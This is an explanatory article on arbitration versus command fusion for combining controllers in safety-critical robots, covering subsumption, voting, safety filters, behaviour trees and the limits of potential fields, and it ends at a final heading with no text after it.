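# Arbitration versus fusion when combining multiple controllers in safety-critical agents

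## What do arbitration and fusion mean?

Arbitration and command fusion are two ways of combining several controllers that share one body or output channel. A controller is a rule that maps the observed situation to an action; it is usually called a policy if a machine learned it from data or by trial. Under arbitration, one controller at a time determines the action. Under command fusion, the system merges the actions that several controllers propose, for example by taking a weighted sum. Roboticists had to find ways to combine controllers in the 1980s, when they began to build mobile robots out of many small controllers working side by side, but the same problem arises wherever two sources of commands reach the same motors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an example of arbitration in which the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision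 Avoidance System detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. A robot arm that follows a weighted average of its operator's joystick command and its own plan uses fusion.

### A robot and a wall

A robot drives along a straight track towards a wall and has to stop at a charging dock just short of it. Its state, which together with its action determines how it will move, consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards it. Its action u is an acceleration between −1 (full braking) and +1 (full acceleration). The constraint is that d never falls below zero. Hobbs and colleagues use the same system, with slightly different symbols, as a running example.

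A state can satisfy the constraint even when a later violation is unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, but it cannot brake in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the constraint now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep satisfying it with the control it has. With a maximum deceleration of 1, the robot needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v, so it is in the safe set as long as v ≤ √(2d), where d is its distance from the wall. It can travel at up to speed 4 when it is eight units from the wall, and up to speed 2 when it is two units away.

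A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, distinguish this from controlled invariance, which requires only that some admissible controller can keep the state inside. The robot's safe set is controlled invariant because full braking keeps the robot in it. It is not forward invariant under a controller that accelerates all the way to the dock. Whether it is forward invariant under a mixture of braking and accelerating depends on the mixing rule, so including a safe controller does not by itself make the combination safe.

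### Selecting one controller

A behaviour is a controller for one narrow task that runs alongside others. Suppose the robot has two behaviours. Seek-goal outputs u = +1 until the dock is near. Avoid-wall outputs u = −1 when the robot is close to the edge of the safe set, and otherwise outputs nothing. *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*, by Scheutz and Andronache, divides the schemes for settling conflicts between behaviours into competitive and cooperative ones, which correspond to arbitration and fusion.

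The simplest competitive scheme is fixed priority, in which the designer gives each behaviour a permanent rank. The best-known example is the subsumption architecture, a layered design from 1986. *Control Arbitration* (O'Reilly, 2005) describes a common implementation in which each behaviour sets a flag when it has a command, and the arbiter passes on the command of the highest-ranked behaviour whose flag is set. If avoid-wall ranks first, the robot brakes whenever avoid-wall is active. State-based selection ties each controller to a situation, often through a finite-state machine. For example, one controller drives the robot until the dock is within reach, then another completes the docking. In a winner-take-all scheme, each behaviour has an activation level that varies continuously, and the behaviour with the highest level controls the motors.

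All of these discard the overridden controller's command, along with any second-best options that all the controllers could have accepted. Kaminka's *Command and Behavior Fusion* gives the example of a robot with an obstacle on its left. The avoidance behaviour accepts headings from 20 to 160 degrees and prefers 90. The goal-seeking behaviour accepts −30 to 30 degrees and prefers 0. Any heading between 20 and 30 degrees would satisfy both, but no ranking of the two behaviours can select one, because each outputs only its preferred heading.

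Selection can also waste motion. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues, 2026) notes that an abrupt switch between learned policies may leave the robot in a state from which the incoming policy cannot succeed. According to the paper, most systems avoid this by first bringing the robot to rest. A humanoid that has to jump while running therefore stops, jumps and starts running again, losing the momentum that would have helped the jump.

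### Merging several proposals

The simplest form of fusion multiplies each command by a weight and adds the results. Several controllers then influence the action at once, and the output changes smoothly if the commands and weights do. But a summed command contains no more information about acceptable alternatives than a selected one. In Kaminka's steering example, the equal-weight average of 90 and 0 degrees is 45 degrees, which falls outside the goal-seeking range. The sum may also be an action that nobody has tested. Gigliotti and colleagues note that a blend of two policies is not guaranteed to be competent in states where each is competent alone, and that this problem gets worse when both control the same joints.

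In action voting, each controller scores every candidate action, not just the one it prefers. The system adds up the scores and chooses the action with the highest total. Kaminka gives an example with four candidate headings, first using equal weights and then weights that depend on how close the obstacle is.

| Heading | Avoidance score | Goal-seeking score | Equal weights | Obstacle close (avoidance ×2, goal ×0.5) | Obstacle not close (avoidance ×0.5, goal ×2) |
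|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | −20 | +25 | +5 | −27.5 | **+40** |
| 20° | −10 | +5 | −5 | −17.5 | +5 |
| 30° | +30 | +10 | **+40** | +65 | +35 |
| 160° | +60 | −30 | +30 | **+105** | −30 |

With equal weights, 30 degrees wins, though neither behaviour ranks it first. When the obstacle is farther away, −20 degrees wins despite having the lowest avoidance score of the four. Voting discards the source of each score, so the total no longer shows which behaviour marked an action down or whether a collision was the reason. Kaminka warns that if the robot votes on speed and heading separately, it may take its speed from one behaviour and its heading from another, a pair that neither proposed.

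### Where the two meet

Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, compare two ways for a person to correct a robot arm while it runs a learned policy. In the older method a gate with the value 0 or 1 gives the arm either to the person or to the policy. In the newer one, during a correction, the arm executes

(1 − α) × the person's action + α × the policy's action,

where the blending weight α can take any value from 0 to 1. The gate is the special case in which α takes only the end values. A blending weight that reaches 1 is a takeover.

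The robot at the wall cannot avoid this limit. If avoid-wall has weight w, the merged command is (1 − w)(+1) + w(−1) = 1 − 2w. At equal weights the command is 0, so the robot coasts. At the edge of the safe set, only full braking keeps the robot inside, and 1 − 2w equals −1 only when w = 1. So as long as seek-goal keeps commanding full acceleration, a weighted sum can protect the robot there only by giving avoid-wall all the weight, which is arbitration.

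Voting combines many scores but, like arbitration, outputs a single action without averaging. It differs from arbitration in that it selects an action rather than a controller.

Authors do not agree on what these words mean. In *DAMN*, which describes a voting architecture for mobile robots, Rosenblatt (1997) calls the component that combines the votes an arbiter and calls its work command fusion. O'Reilly lists averaging, taking turns and voting as things an arbiter might do. Smith and colleagues call α an "arbitration function", although its purpose is to blend. Scheutz and Andronache complain that the literature sometimes treats "behaviour selection", "coordination" and "arbitration" as synonyms and sometimes as separate processes. The label is a less reliable guide than whether the motors receive one controller's own command or something made from several.

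### Correcting a single command

A third family uses one primary controller, which is capable but unverified, and a safety filter that changes its commands only as much as a constraint requires. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) divides the filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces unsafe ones.

Some filters intervene by switching. In the version that *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) sets out, the filter predicts the state one time step ahead under the desired command. If that state lies in the safe set, the command passes unaltered; if not, the filter substitutes the command of a backup controller, a simpler one that engineers have verified. This is arbitration with a safety test as the switch. The optimisation filter in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025)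 belongs to the third family proper. At each moment it computes

the u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to every safety condition holding for u,

where u_des is the primary controller's desired command. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, derive their safety condition from a barrier function, a function h that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and limits how fast the system may approach its edge.

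For the robot moving towards the wall, we can use h = 2d − v². Suppose the filter lets h fall no faster than its own current value per unit of time, and the robot is travelling at speed 2 with a primary controller that always commands full acceleration. Six units from the wall, the filter leaves the command unchanged. At four units it reduces the acceleration to zero, at three it brakes at half strength, and at two, on the edge of the safe set, it brakes fully. The constraint alone determines the size of each correction, without a second controller or a chosen weight, even though the outputs look like those of a blend.

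*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) makes a related distinction between shared-control schemes that combine human and autonomous commands in parallel and those that put the two in series. A safety filter works in series with the controller it supervises.

### What distinguishes one scheme from another

| Scheme | What goes in | What comes out | Which component can veto an action |
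|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | one command per active behaviour | the top-ranked active behaviour's command | the top-ranked one, by replacing the command |
| State-based selection | the current state | the command of the controller tied to that state | none, unless the designer reserves a state for it |
| Winner-take-all | an activation level per behaviour | the most active behaviour's command | none |
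| Summed commands | one command per controller | a weighted sum | none, unless its weight can reach 1 |
| Action voting | a score for every action | the action with the best total | none, unless scores can be unlimited |
| Minimal correction | one command and a set of constraints | the nearest command that meets them | every constraint |

Commands, scores and constraints carry different amounts of information. A command specifies one action, a score grades an action against its alternatives, and a constraint rules actions out without recommending any. Learned systems also use values, which estimate the total future reward that follows an action. Values can be combined arithmetically, like scores, but they account for consequences further in the future.

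Authority can be fixed or depend on the state. O'Reilly reports the roboticist Joseph Jones's view that a fixed ranking is almost always enough if the designer has divided up the task well. She adds that changing priorities are hard to follow in the code and can end up reordering in a cycle. Kaminka gives a reason to let authority change. Suppose one rule sets the speed to "fast" when the goal is far and another sets it to "stop" when an obstacle is close. A compromise with constant weights may not slow the robot enough. One remedy is to give avoidance more weight near obstacles.

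Even a behaviour with a large weight can be outvoted. In Kaminka's account of voting, scores can range from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a behaviour can in principle forbid an action by scoring it minus infinity, which no finite sum of favourable scores can outweigh. Constraints forbid actions by construction, but several together may leave no permissible command, so *Physical AI* lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the things a filter needs.

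### Three ways to fail

The first failure is a broken constraint, such as the robot hitting a wall, and it can happen even when every component is sound. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) notes that linearly blending a safe operator input with a safe autonomous input can produce an unsafe trajectory. This would happen if one input steered left of a pillar and the other steered right. Scheutz and Andronache give a smaller example, in which a robot could move left or down but the diagonal between the two is blocked.

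Oscillation and deadlock are failures to make progress. Ames and colleagues trace the distinction between safety and liveness to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced safety as a property of programs in 1977. Safety means that bad things do not happen, and liveness means that good things eventually do. A robot that brakes forever is safe but never reaches its dock. Chattering is rapid switching back and forth near a decision boundary. It arises if avoid-wall slows the robot just enough that avoid-wall deactivates, seek-goal speeds the robot up again, and the cycle repeats. Adding commands can also stall a robot, as in potential fields, where attraction to the goal and repulsion from an obstacle may cancel. But fusion sometimes solves the problem. Scheutz and Andronache pair their example of a blocked diagonal with one in which the diagonal is the only way through. In that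 case, no sequence of the robot's single behaviours reaches the goal, but a combination of two does.

The third failure is domination by a bad component, which may cause a collision or a standstill. If a jammed sensor reports a wall everywhere, a top-ranked avoid-wall behaviour will hold the robot at its starting point indefinitely without breaking any constraint. A weighted sum limits this damage. With commands between −1 and +1, a component with a fixed weight of 0.25 can shift the result by at most 0.5, however faulty it is. But the same limit applies to avoid-wall when its sensor works and the wall is real, and at the edge of the safe set avoid-wall needs a weight of 1.

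## How did robots with fixed priorities perform?

Until the mid-1980s most mobile robots ran a chain of programs. One interpreted the sensors and built a model of the surroundings, another planned a route through the model, and another carried out the plan. Gat writes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and that after one unexpected result the robot carried out the remaining steps in the wrong circumstances. Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed the subsumption architecture as an alternative in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He divided the program by task instead of by stage of processing. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and the lowest layer can run the robot by itself.

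### Layers, wires and overrides

Brooks first built a complete controller for the simplest task, avoiding objects. He debugged this layer thoroughly and did not change it afterward. The second layer added wandering, and the third added exploring. He planned eight levels, the last of which would reason about how objects behave. A new layer can read signals inside the layers below it and replace some of them, while the lower layers keep running as before.

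Each layer consists of small modules. A module is a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Modules send each other messages along fixed connections, which Brooks calls wires. The modules share no memory, and no central program coordinates them. Each input keeps only the latest message, so messages often get lost.

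Higher layers override lower ones by suppression or inhibition. Suppression replaces the usual messages entering a module with the higher layer's own messages for a set time. Inhibition blocks the messages a module sends, without replacing them.

In the 1986 design, a single message could take over a wire for a long period that the designer had set in advance. By the time of *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks had cut this period to two ticks of the robot's clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. A higher layer then had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashed and stopped sending them, the layers below regained control of the motors almost at once. The robot still had no protection from a higher layer that kept sending bad commands.

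### The layers of Allen

Brooks's first robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors and did most of its computing on a separate machine, over a radio link. Its bottom layer reacted to obstacles in two ways. The Feelforce module treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and added up the forces. When the total became significant, the Runaway module sent a heading to the Turn module, which rotated the robot and then passed the command to the Forward module. Separately, when the Collide module detected an object straight ahead, it sent Forward a halt signal.

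With only this layer running, Allen found a large empty space and stayed there until something approached, then moved away. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

The second layer made Allen wander. Its Wander module chose a new heading about every ten seconds, and its Avoid module added the repulsive force from the bottom layer to that heading. The resulting command usually pointed the robot roughly the right way but clear of obvious obstacles, and it suppressed Runaway's command at the input to Turn. The third layer looked for distant places that seemed reachable and produced headings towards them. These headings suppressed Wander's but still went through Avoid before reaching the motors.

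Allen used both arbitration and fusion. Suppression determined whether Wander or the exploring layer set the desired heading, and a vector sum inside Avoid combined that heading with the repulsion from obstacles.

### Which layer has the last word?

Subsumption puts collision avoidance in the lowest layer, and every layer added later may override it. While the robot Allen wandered, any command from Avoid blocked Runaway's commands to the motors. Allen still kept away from obstacles because its designer made two choices that the architecture's rules do not require: Avoid included the repulsive force in its own calculation, and no higher layer had a wire that could block the halt signal.

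Suppose a robot's designer builds avoid-wall first, then adds seek-goal as a higher layer that suppresses avoid-wall's commands at the motor input. As the robot nears a wall, avoid-wall correctly commands full braking, but seek-goal blocks the command and accelerates the robot into the wall. If the brake has its own wire that seek-goal cannot suppress, the robot can stop. The avoidance layer's rank is therefore little guide to safety unless one also knows which of its wires the other layers can suppress.

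In some of Brooks's later robots the lowest layer took priority, while in others a higher layer could override it. Tom and Jerry were toy cars whose three-layer program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. Their top layer chased moving objects, but the collision behaviour in the bottom layer stopped them from hitting what they chased. Squirt, a robot of about 50 grams, normally hid in the dark. When it heard a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, a higher layer suppressed the hiding behaviour and sent the robot in a straight line towards the noise. The light sensor regained its influence only when that movement timed out. Temporarily overriding a lower behaviour is harmless when a robot is looking for a new hiding place, but it would be dangerous if that behaviour prevented collisions.

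### From navigation to fetching cans

In the 1986 paper, Brooks reports that Allen ran for several hours without hitting a fixed or moving obstacle. He adds that the moving obstacles moved slowly, and that a fast object or a very cluttered room might cause a collision. Those hours in a laboratory and a machine room are good evidence that the layers worked together but weak evidence about rare failures, and they do not test whether the halt reflex leaves enough distance to brake at higher speeds. Tom and Jerry moved fast relative to the range of their sensors, so their designers had to add active braking.

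Allen also got stuck at times. If a sonar error led it to choose a goal behind a wall, Avoid added the pull of the goal to the push of the wall, and the two nearly cancelled. The remaining movement was too small for Avoid to issue a command, so the robot stood still until a module in the exploring layer above detected that it was idle and started a search for another destination.

Gat credits subsumption with dramatic early success in collision-free navigation. Subsumption robots were driving quickly around the laboratory while plan-based robots were still computing. But he also describes a fault that no ranking of behaviours can fix. Sonar pulses can bounce off a smooth surface at an angle and never return to the sensor, so a robot that reacts only to its current readings may hit a wall it detected a moment earlier. The avoidance behaviour could have top priority and still do nothing, because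 its input shows no obstacle. Gat's remedy is to have the robot remember the wall for a while.

The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which Jonathan Connell programmed to wander through offices, find empty soda cans and take them away. It had 24 small processors, 30 infrared proximity sensors, a laser system for measuring depth and an arm driven by 15 behaviours. Each behaviour read the sensors and sent its commands to a network that arbitrated between them, without exchanging messages with the other behaviours. The program that found cans steered the robot until its arm was in front of one. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and started to search when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving a signal that a can was there. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers.

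This design let Herbert take advantage of accidents. If a person put a can in its hand, the hand grasped it and the arm retracted, just as if the robot had found the can itself. Brooks sees this as a benefit of using the world to communicate. Yet Gat calls Herbert very unreliable and says there is no record of it ever retrieving a can flawlessly. Writing in the late 1990s, he adds that no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. A long task is harder than wandering because it depends on many handovers from one behaviour to the next.

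Gat contrasts Herbert with two robots from his own line of research. Tooth, completed in 1989, was 30 centimetres long and had two 8-bit microcontrollers with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb used as a beacon. Rocky III did a similar job outdoors a year later. Their software also had layers, but the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of suppressing their results. An avoidance layer that receives a desired heading as input can still adjust it before sending commands to the motors, as Avoid did in Allen. According to Gat, both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing.

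The comparison favours passing information down, but the robots and their tasks also differed. Gat points out that Herbert was a much more ambitious robot, which had to find its cans with a vision system based on structured light. Tooth had simpler sensors and an easier target. Nobody ran the same robot on the same task with both kinds of connection, so the difference in reliability may be due as much to the task as to the architecture. Tooth and Rocky III also had to be reprogrammed to do a different task.

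### Hartley and Pipitone's aircraft

In 1991 Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone published the results of using subsumption to control a simulated aircraft. Their main complaint, which Gat quotes, was that the architecture is "not sufficiently modular". Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers cannot design the layers independently, and the upper layers become increasingly complex. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller.

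Brooks reported that he could add layers without changing the old ones, but each new layer depends on the internal signals of the layers below it. An engineer who later changes a lower layer therefore has to check every wire that enters it from above. This is a serious problem for a safety-critical system, since a correction to the collision-avoidance layer can disturb behaviours that had already passed their tests.

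Hartley and Pipitone also tried having the behaviours communicate through the world, as Herbert's did. They found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could call for different actions depending on context. For instance, an aircraft flying low with its nose down might be landing or about to crash.

Hartley and Pipitone also objected to the ranking itself. Deciding which of two behaviours was higher was sometimes artificial, and "sometimes the low level should override higher levels". Gat notes that this problem is fundamental, because subsumption can combine behaviours only by having higher levels override lower ones, and Hartley and Pipitone found that this was often the wrong way to combine them. The criticism applies to subsumption as an engineering method. Brooks also proposed it as an approach to understanding intelligence, which an aircraft simulation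 does not test.

David Payton and Julio Rosenblatt objected on other grounds, that priorities discard information about acceptable alternatives, and turned to voting.

### Brooks's own questions

By 1990 Brooks had revised parts of his own design with a new programming language, the Behavior Language, which grouped modules into behaviours and prevented one behaviour from reaching inside another. This addressed part of the modularity problem, but in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* he still treated how to resolve conflicts as an unsolved problem. He asked whether behaviour selection should be central or distributed, and whether priorities should be fixed or change while the robot runs. No theory connected the answers to what a designer wants from a robot, such as recharging when its batteries are low and not switching rapidly between inconsistent behaviours.

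He also noted that nobody knew how well these schemes would scale to larger systems, and that nobody had analytic tools to predict the conflicts that might arise when behaviours were combined. The lack of tools matters more for safety, because without them an engineer can find a bad interaction only by running the robot until it happens.

Brooks tried to make priorities depend on circumstances in Attila, a six-legged robot with 23 actuators and about 150 sensors. *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors* describes the mechanism, which was modelled on animal hormones. Any process can raise the level of a shared condition, such as "drowsiness" or "panic", on a scale from 0 to 15. By default the level falls by one twelfth of a unit per second, so a condition at its maximum takes three minutes to fade. The conditions raise or lower each behaviour's activation level, and a behaviour switches on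 when its activation level passes a threshold. After a walk over rough ground, for example, the robot was more likely to react fearfully when something touched its whisker.

At that point Attila had behaviours only for walking and basic survival, and the paper gives no comparison with fixed priorities. Brooks thought the number of conditions would have to stay small, because their interactions would otherwise become unmanageable. He also expected that more sophisticated behaviours might one day need to suppress parts of the hormone system. Designers would then again have to decide when a higher layer may overrule a lower one that keeps the robot intact.

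### Trees of decisions

An alternative to subsumption was already under discussion at MIT in 1986, the year subsumption appeared. *Critical Analysis of Programming in Societies of Behaviors* (Cudhea, 1986) compares Brooks's approach with a proposal by Leslie Kaelbling of SRI International. Kaelbling arranged behaviours as the leaves of a tree. At each branching point, a mediator combined the proposals from below or chose between them, then passed one result upwards, and the root controlled the vehicle. One mediator could use fixed priorities while another took a weighted sum of commands.

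The tree limits how far a change can spread. To add a behaviour, an engineer has to change at most the mediators on the path from the new leaf to the root, and can check the behaviour against its neighbours instead of the whole program. Kaelbling also wanted to keep knowledge of the context in the mediators because, in her view, a behaviour that has to compute its own importance relative to all the others is no longer independent of them. Cudhea agrees but notes the concern of Brooks's group that an elaborate mediator can become a bottleneck in a robot that must react in real time.

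Behaviour trees, which game programmers developed to control computer characters and roboticists later adopted, have a similar structure. Their leaves are conditions and actions. The root sends a signal, called a tick, down the tree many times a second, and each leaf that receives it returns "success", "failure" or "running". A fallback node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first that does not fail. A sequence node ticks its children in the same order but continues only while each one succeeds.

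A fallback node is therefore a fixed-priority arbiter, and Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren show in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2018) that behaviour trees can reproduce the subsumption architecture. Unlike a subsumption layer, a subtree cannot replace signals inside its neighbour. It affects the choice only through what it returns, so an engineer can rewrite it without tracing connections from higher layers. Priority depends only on position, so if a designer puts collision avoidance on the left, nothing added later to its right can override it. The "failure" result also lets a subtree follow Gat's recommendation for low-level controllers. Since no behaviour on a real robot always works, Gat recommends that each should at least detect when it has failed, so that another part of the system can respond.

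Colledanchise and Ögren also prove a condition under which such an arrangement is safe. They consider a sequence node with a protective subtree on the left and an arbitrary task on the right. The protective subtree returns "success" while the state is within a comfortable set, and otherwise acts to bring it back. The combination never enters the forbidden region if the protective subtree can recover from every state that the task could reach in one tick after leaving the comfortable set. The task needs no verification beyond a limit on how far it can move the state in one tick.

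Suppose the robot approaching the wall ticks its tree every 0.1 units of time and travels at speed 2, with the wall 2.1 units away. It can still stop, since it needs only 2 units. If the condition tests only whether the robot is in the safe set now, seek-goal can accelerate for one more tick. By the end of that tick, the robot has covered 0.205 units and reached speed 2.1. It now needs 2.205 units to stop, but only 1.895 remain. Even with top priority, the protective subtree has to take over at 2.41 units to keep the robot safe at speed 2. A single threshold can also cause chattering.

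### Checking commands in automated driving

Arbitration graphs originated in robot soccer, and engineers have since used them for automated driving. The leaves of the graph are behaviours, such as following a lane or changing to another one. Each behaviour has one condition that must hold for it to start and another for it to continue. The nodes above them, called arbitrators, choose among the available behaviours by a fixed ranking, by estimated cost or by another rule, and arbitrators can be nested.

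A ranking of this kind selects a behaviour without checking the command it produces. A lane change may be permissible in general while the planner's particular trajectory cuts off another car. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Piotr Spieker, Nick Le Large and Martin Lauer, 2024) therefore adds a verification step. The arbitrator checks the preferred behaviour's command before passing it on, and tries the next behaviour if the command fails. Layers of simpler fallback behaviours remain for when the normal ones are unusable. The same procedure handles a behaviour that produces no valid command because of a software fault.

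They demonstrated the method in a Pac-Man simulation and then applied it to automated driving, where they report a significant reduction in accident risk. The method lets engineers include an experimental behaviour, even at a high rank, without having to trust it. In subsumption, a faulty top layer that kept sending commands would keep control.

Safety then depends on the verifier and the fallbacks rather than on the ranking. If the verifier wrongly predicts how another car will move, it can approve a dangerous trajectory, whatever the order of the behaviours. The verifier also has to confirm that a fallback will still work when the trajectory ends, because a collision-free trajectory can end outside the safe set.

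## What goes wrong when commands are added together?

Ranking behaviours discards every command except one. Other roboticists of the 1980s instead added all the commands together. Their method developed from artificial potential fields, in which imaginary forces pull the robot towards the goal and push it away from obstacles.

A potential assigns a number to every position, like the height on a contour map. It is lowest at the goal and rises near obstacles, and the robot moves downhill. The slope of a sum of potentials is the sum of their slopes, so each obstacle's force can be computed separately. The robot adds the forces at its current position and moves in the direction of the total.

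Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, applied the method to robot arms. High-level planners had traditionally handled collision avoidance. Khatib distributed it between different levels of control so that the robot could react in real time, and let the field change over time to account for moving obstacles.

### Arkin's motor schemas

*Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989) extended the idea from obstacles to behaviours in general. A motor schema is a small program for one task, such as staying on a path, moving to a goal or avoiding one particular obstacle. The schemas are not arranged in layers. Each one outputs a velocity vector, and a separate process adds the vectors, checks that the result is within acceptable bounds and sends it to the motors. The robot starts another copy of the avoidance schema for each new obstacle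 it detects and deletes that copy once the obstacle is out of range.

This had several advantages. The robot computes only one vector per schema at its current position, not the whole field, and the schemas can run in parallel. A programmer can write and test each schema separately. Uncertainty is also easy to include. In Arkin's simulations, an obstacle's repulsion reached further as the robot became more certain that the obstacle existed. The schemas could also produce useful behaviour that nobody had programmed directly. Arkin's robot HARV could drive down the middle of a hall with only two schemas, one that moved it ahead and one that avoided obstacles. It had no model of a hall, but the walls repelled it from opposite sides.

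Arkin conceded that adding vectors might look naive, but reported that it worked quite well in simulation and on the robot. In *Three-dimensional Motor Schema Based Navigation*, he later applied the same method to simulated spacecraft docking in a cluttered area.

### Left, right and the post in the middle

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a post. One behaviour steers 30 degrees left, and another steers 30 degrees right. Either command alone would avoid the post. If each is a vector of length 1, representing full speed, each has a forward part of 0.87 and a sideways part of 0.5, one to the left and the other to the right. The sideways parts cancel, so the average command drives the robot straight into the post at 87 per cent of full speed.

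Unequal weights help only if they are very unequal. If the left-steering behaviour has weight w and the other has 1 − w, the robot turns left by an angle θ, where

tan θ = (2w − 1) tan 30°.

If the robot has to turn at least 20 degrees to clear the post, w must be above about 0.82 or below about 0.18, and every weight in between causes a collision. Changing the weights smoothly does not remove the danger, because they must pass through this range as the robot switches from left to right. Averaging commands is harmless only if the commands between the original ones are also safe, and here some of them steer the robot into the post.

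### Four faults of potential fields

The most thorough criticism came from Koren and Borenstein (1991), two engineers at the University of Michigan who had built a potential-field controller themselves. *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation* describes a robot that divides the floor into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres and records a confidence value for the presence of an obstacle in each cell. A window of 33 by 33 cells moves with the robot. Each occupied cell in the window repels the robot with a force proportional to the cell's confidence value and inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the robot. The goal attracts the robot with a constant force. The robot steers in the direction of the sum of these forces, and turns faster the further its heading is from that direction.

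Koren and Borenstein identified four faults that they considered inherent in the method. The robot can get trapped, fail to pass between closely spaced obstacles, oscillate beside an obstacle, or oscillate in a narrow passage.

It was already well known that robots can get trapped at local minima, places away from the goal where the potential is lower than everywhere nearby. The usual example is a U-shaped obstacle, which the robot enters because the goal is on the far side, then stalls at the end wall. Allen stalled in a similar way when it chose a goal behind a wall. Arkin compares a robot in this position to a fly at a window. HARV rocked about at the end of a hall until somebody opened the door, and then continued.

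A robot can also stall in the open. Arkin describes a robot that has to stay on a sidewalk and avoid obstacles. When something blocks the whole sidewalk, the outputs of the two schemas cancel and the robot stops. His solution was to have the path schema weaken its output when it detects that the robot has stopped, so that the robot can go around over the grass. In a hall, the same adjustment would drive the robot into a wall, so the path schema keeps its full strength and the robot requests a new route. Deciding which schema can be weakened therefore requires knowing what each one protects, and the vectors do not contain that information.

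Doorways cause trouble because both sides of the frame repel the robot. Suppose a robot stands one metre in front of the centre of a doorway one metre wide, and each doorpost repels it with 0.6 times the attraction of the goal. The sideways parts of the two forces cancel, but the backward parts add up to 1.07 times the attraction, so the robot turns away from an opening that it might fit through. With only one post, the backward force would have been 0.54 times the attraction, and the robot would have gone past. It was also hard to get HARV through a normal doorway while it was in continuous motion, and Arkin had to choose the strengths of the schemas and the angle of approach with some care.

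### A stability condition for corridors

Oscillation needs more explanation, because it does not show up in a drawing of the forces. Koren and Borenstein combined the robot and its surroundings in one differential equation. It contains the robot's speed V, the sampling time T between one update of the command and the next, and the time constant τ of the steering motor. The time constant measures how slowly the steering responds to a command, and it depends on the robot's mass. Another quantity, N, is the amount by which the commanded heading changes, in radians, for every metre that the robot moves towards or away from the wall. For small angles and short sampling times, the robot's path is stable if

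NV(T + τ) < 1.

The product V(T + τ) is roughly the distance the robot covers before its steering responds to a change. If the commanded heading changes a lot over that distance, the robot is always correcting for a position it has already left. In a corridor, it drifts left, receives a command to turn right, completes the turn after crossing the centre line, and then has to make a larger correction on the other side.

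The corridor formula follows from the same condition. Let W be the robot's width, L the distance from the centre line to either wall, and f the ratio of the repulsive force constant to the attractive one. If repulsion falls with the nth power of distance, each wall repels a robot on the centre line with f(W/L)ⁿ times the attraction of the goal, and the two forces cancel. When the robot is a small distance x off the centre line, they differ by about 2nfWⁿx/Lⁿ⁺¹. For small angles this difference is also the commanded heading, so N is 2nfWⁿ/Lⁿ⁺¹. Substituting it gives Koren and Borenstein's condition for a narrow passage:

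Lⁿ⁺¹ > 2nWⁿV(T + τ)f.

The robot CARMEL travelled at 0.8 metres per second, with a sampling time of 0.065 seconds, a time constant of 0.3 seconds, n = 2 and an average f of 0.8. If W is 0.8 metres, the diameter of the robot's ring of sensors, L must exceed about 0.84 metres. A robot 0.8 metres wide therefore needs a corridor about 1.7 metres wide to drive steadily.

Weakening the repulsion, as the condition seems to suggest, would have made CARMEL hit a small obstacle at full speed. Koren and Borenstein had chosen f by driving the robot at such an obstacle and finding the value at which it just barely avoided a collision.

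A repulsion strong enough for a single wall can also be too strong for a corridor. When the goal is on the other side of a single wall, stronger repulsion makes the robot steadier, because it settles further from the wall, where the force changes more gradually. In a corridor, it cannot move further from one wall without getting closer to the other. With CARMEL's values, the formulas give a minimum f of about 3.8 for a single wall with the goal 20 degrees off the perpendicular, but a maximum of about 1.3 for a corridor two metres wide.

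### What happened on CARMEL

CARMEL weighed about 125 kilograms and carried 24 ultrasonic sensors. Koren and Borenstein switched the sensors off for these experiments and entered the obstacles in the grid by hand so that every run had the same conditions. The robot's mass, motors and computing delays were still real.

In one run the robot, CARMEL, had to travel along a wall between it and the goal. Its path was fairly straight until a discontinuity in the wall set off unstable swerving. In the corridor runs, the left wall jutted into the passage at the four-metre mark. CARMEL adjusted its path smoothly in a wide corridor, but in a narrow one the same disturbance started oscillations that ended in a collision.

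Sensor noise cannot have caused the oscillations, because the obstacles were entered by hand. The robot hit a wall even though it had an exact map of the walls. But the paper shows only one run in each corridor. The runs confirm that the instability is real and that width matters, but they are too few to test whether the instability begins at the width the formula predicts.

### Why slow robots hide the problem

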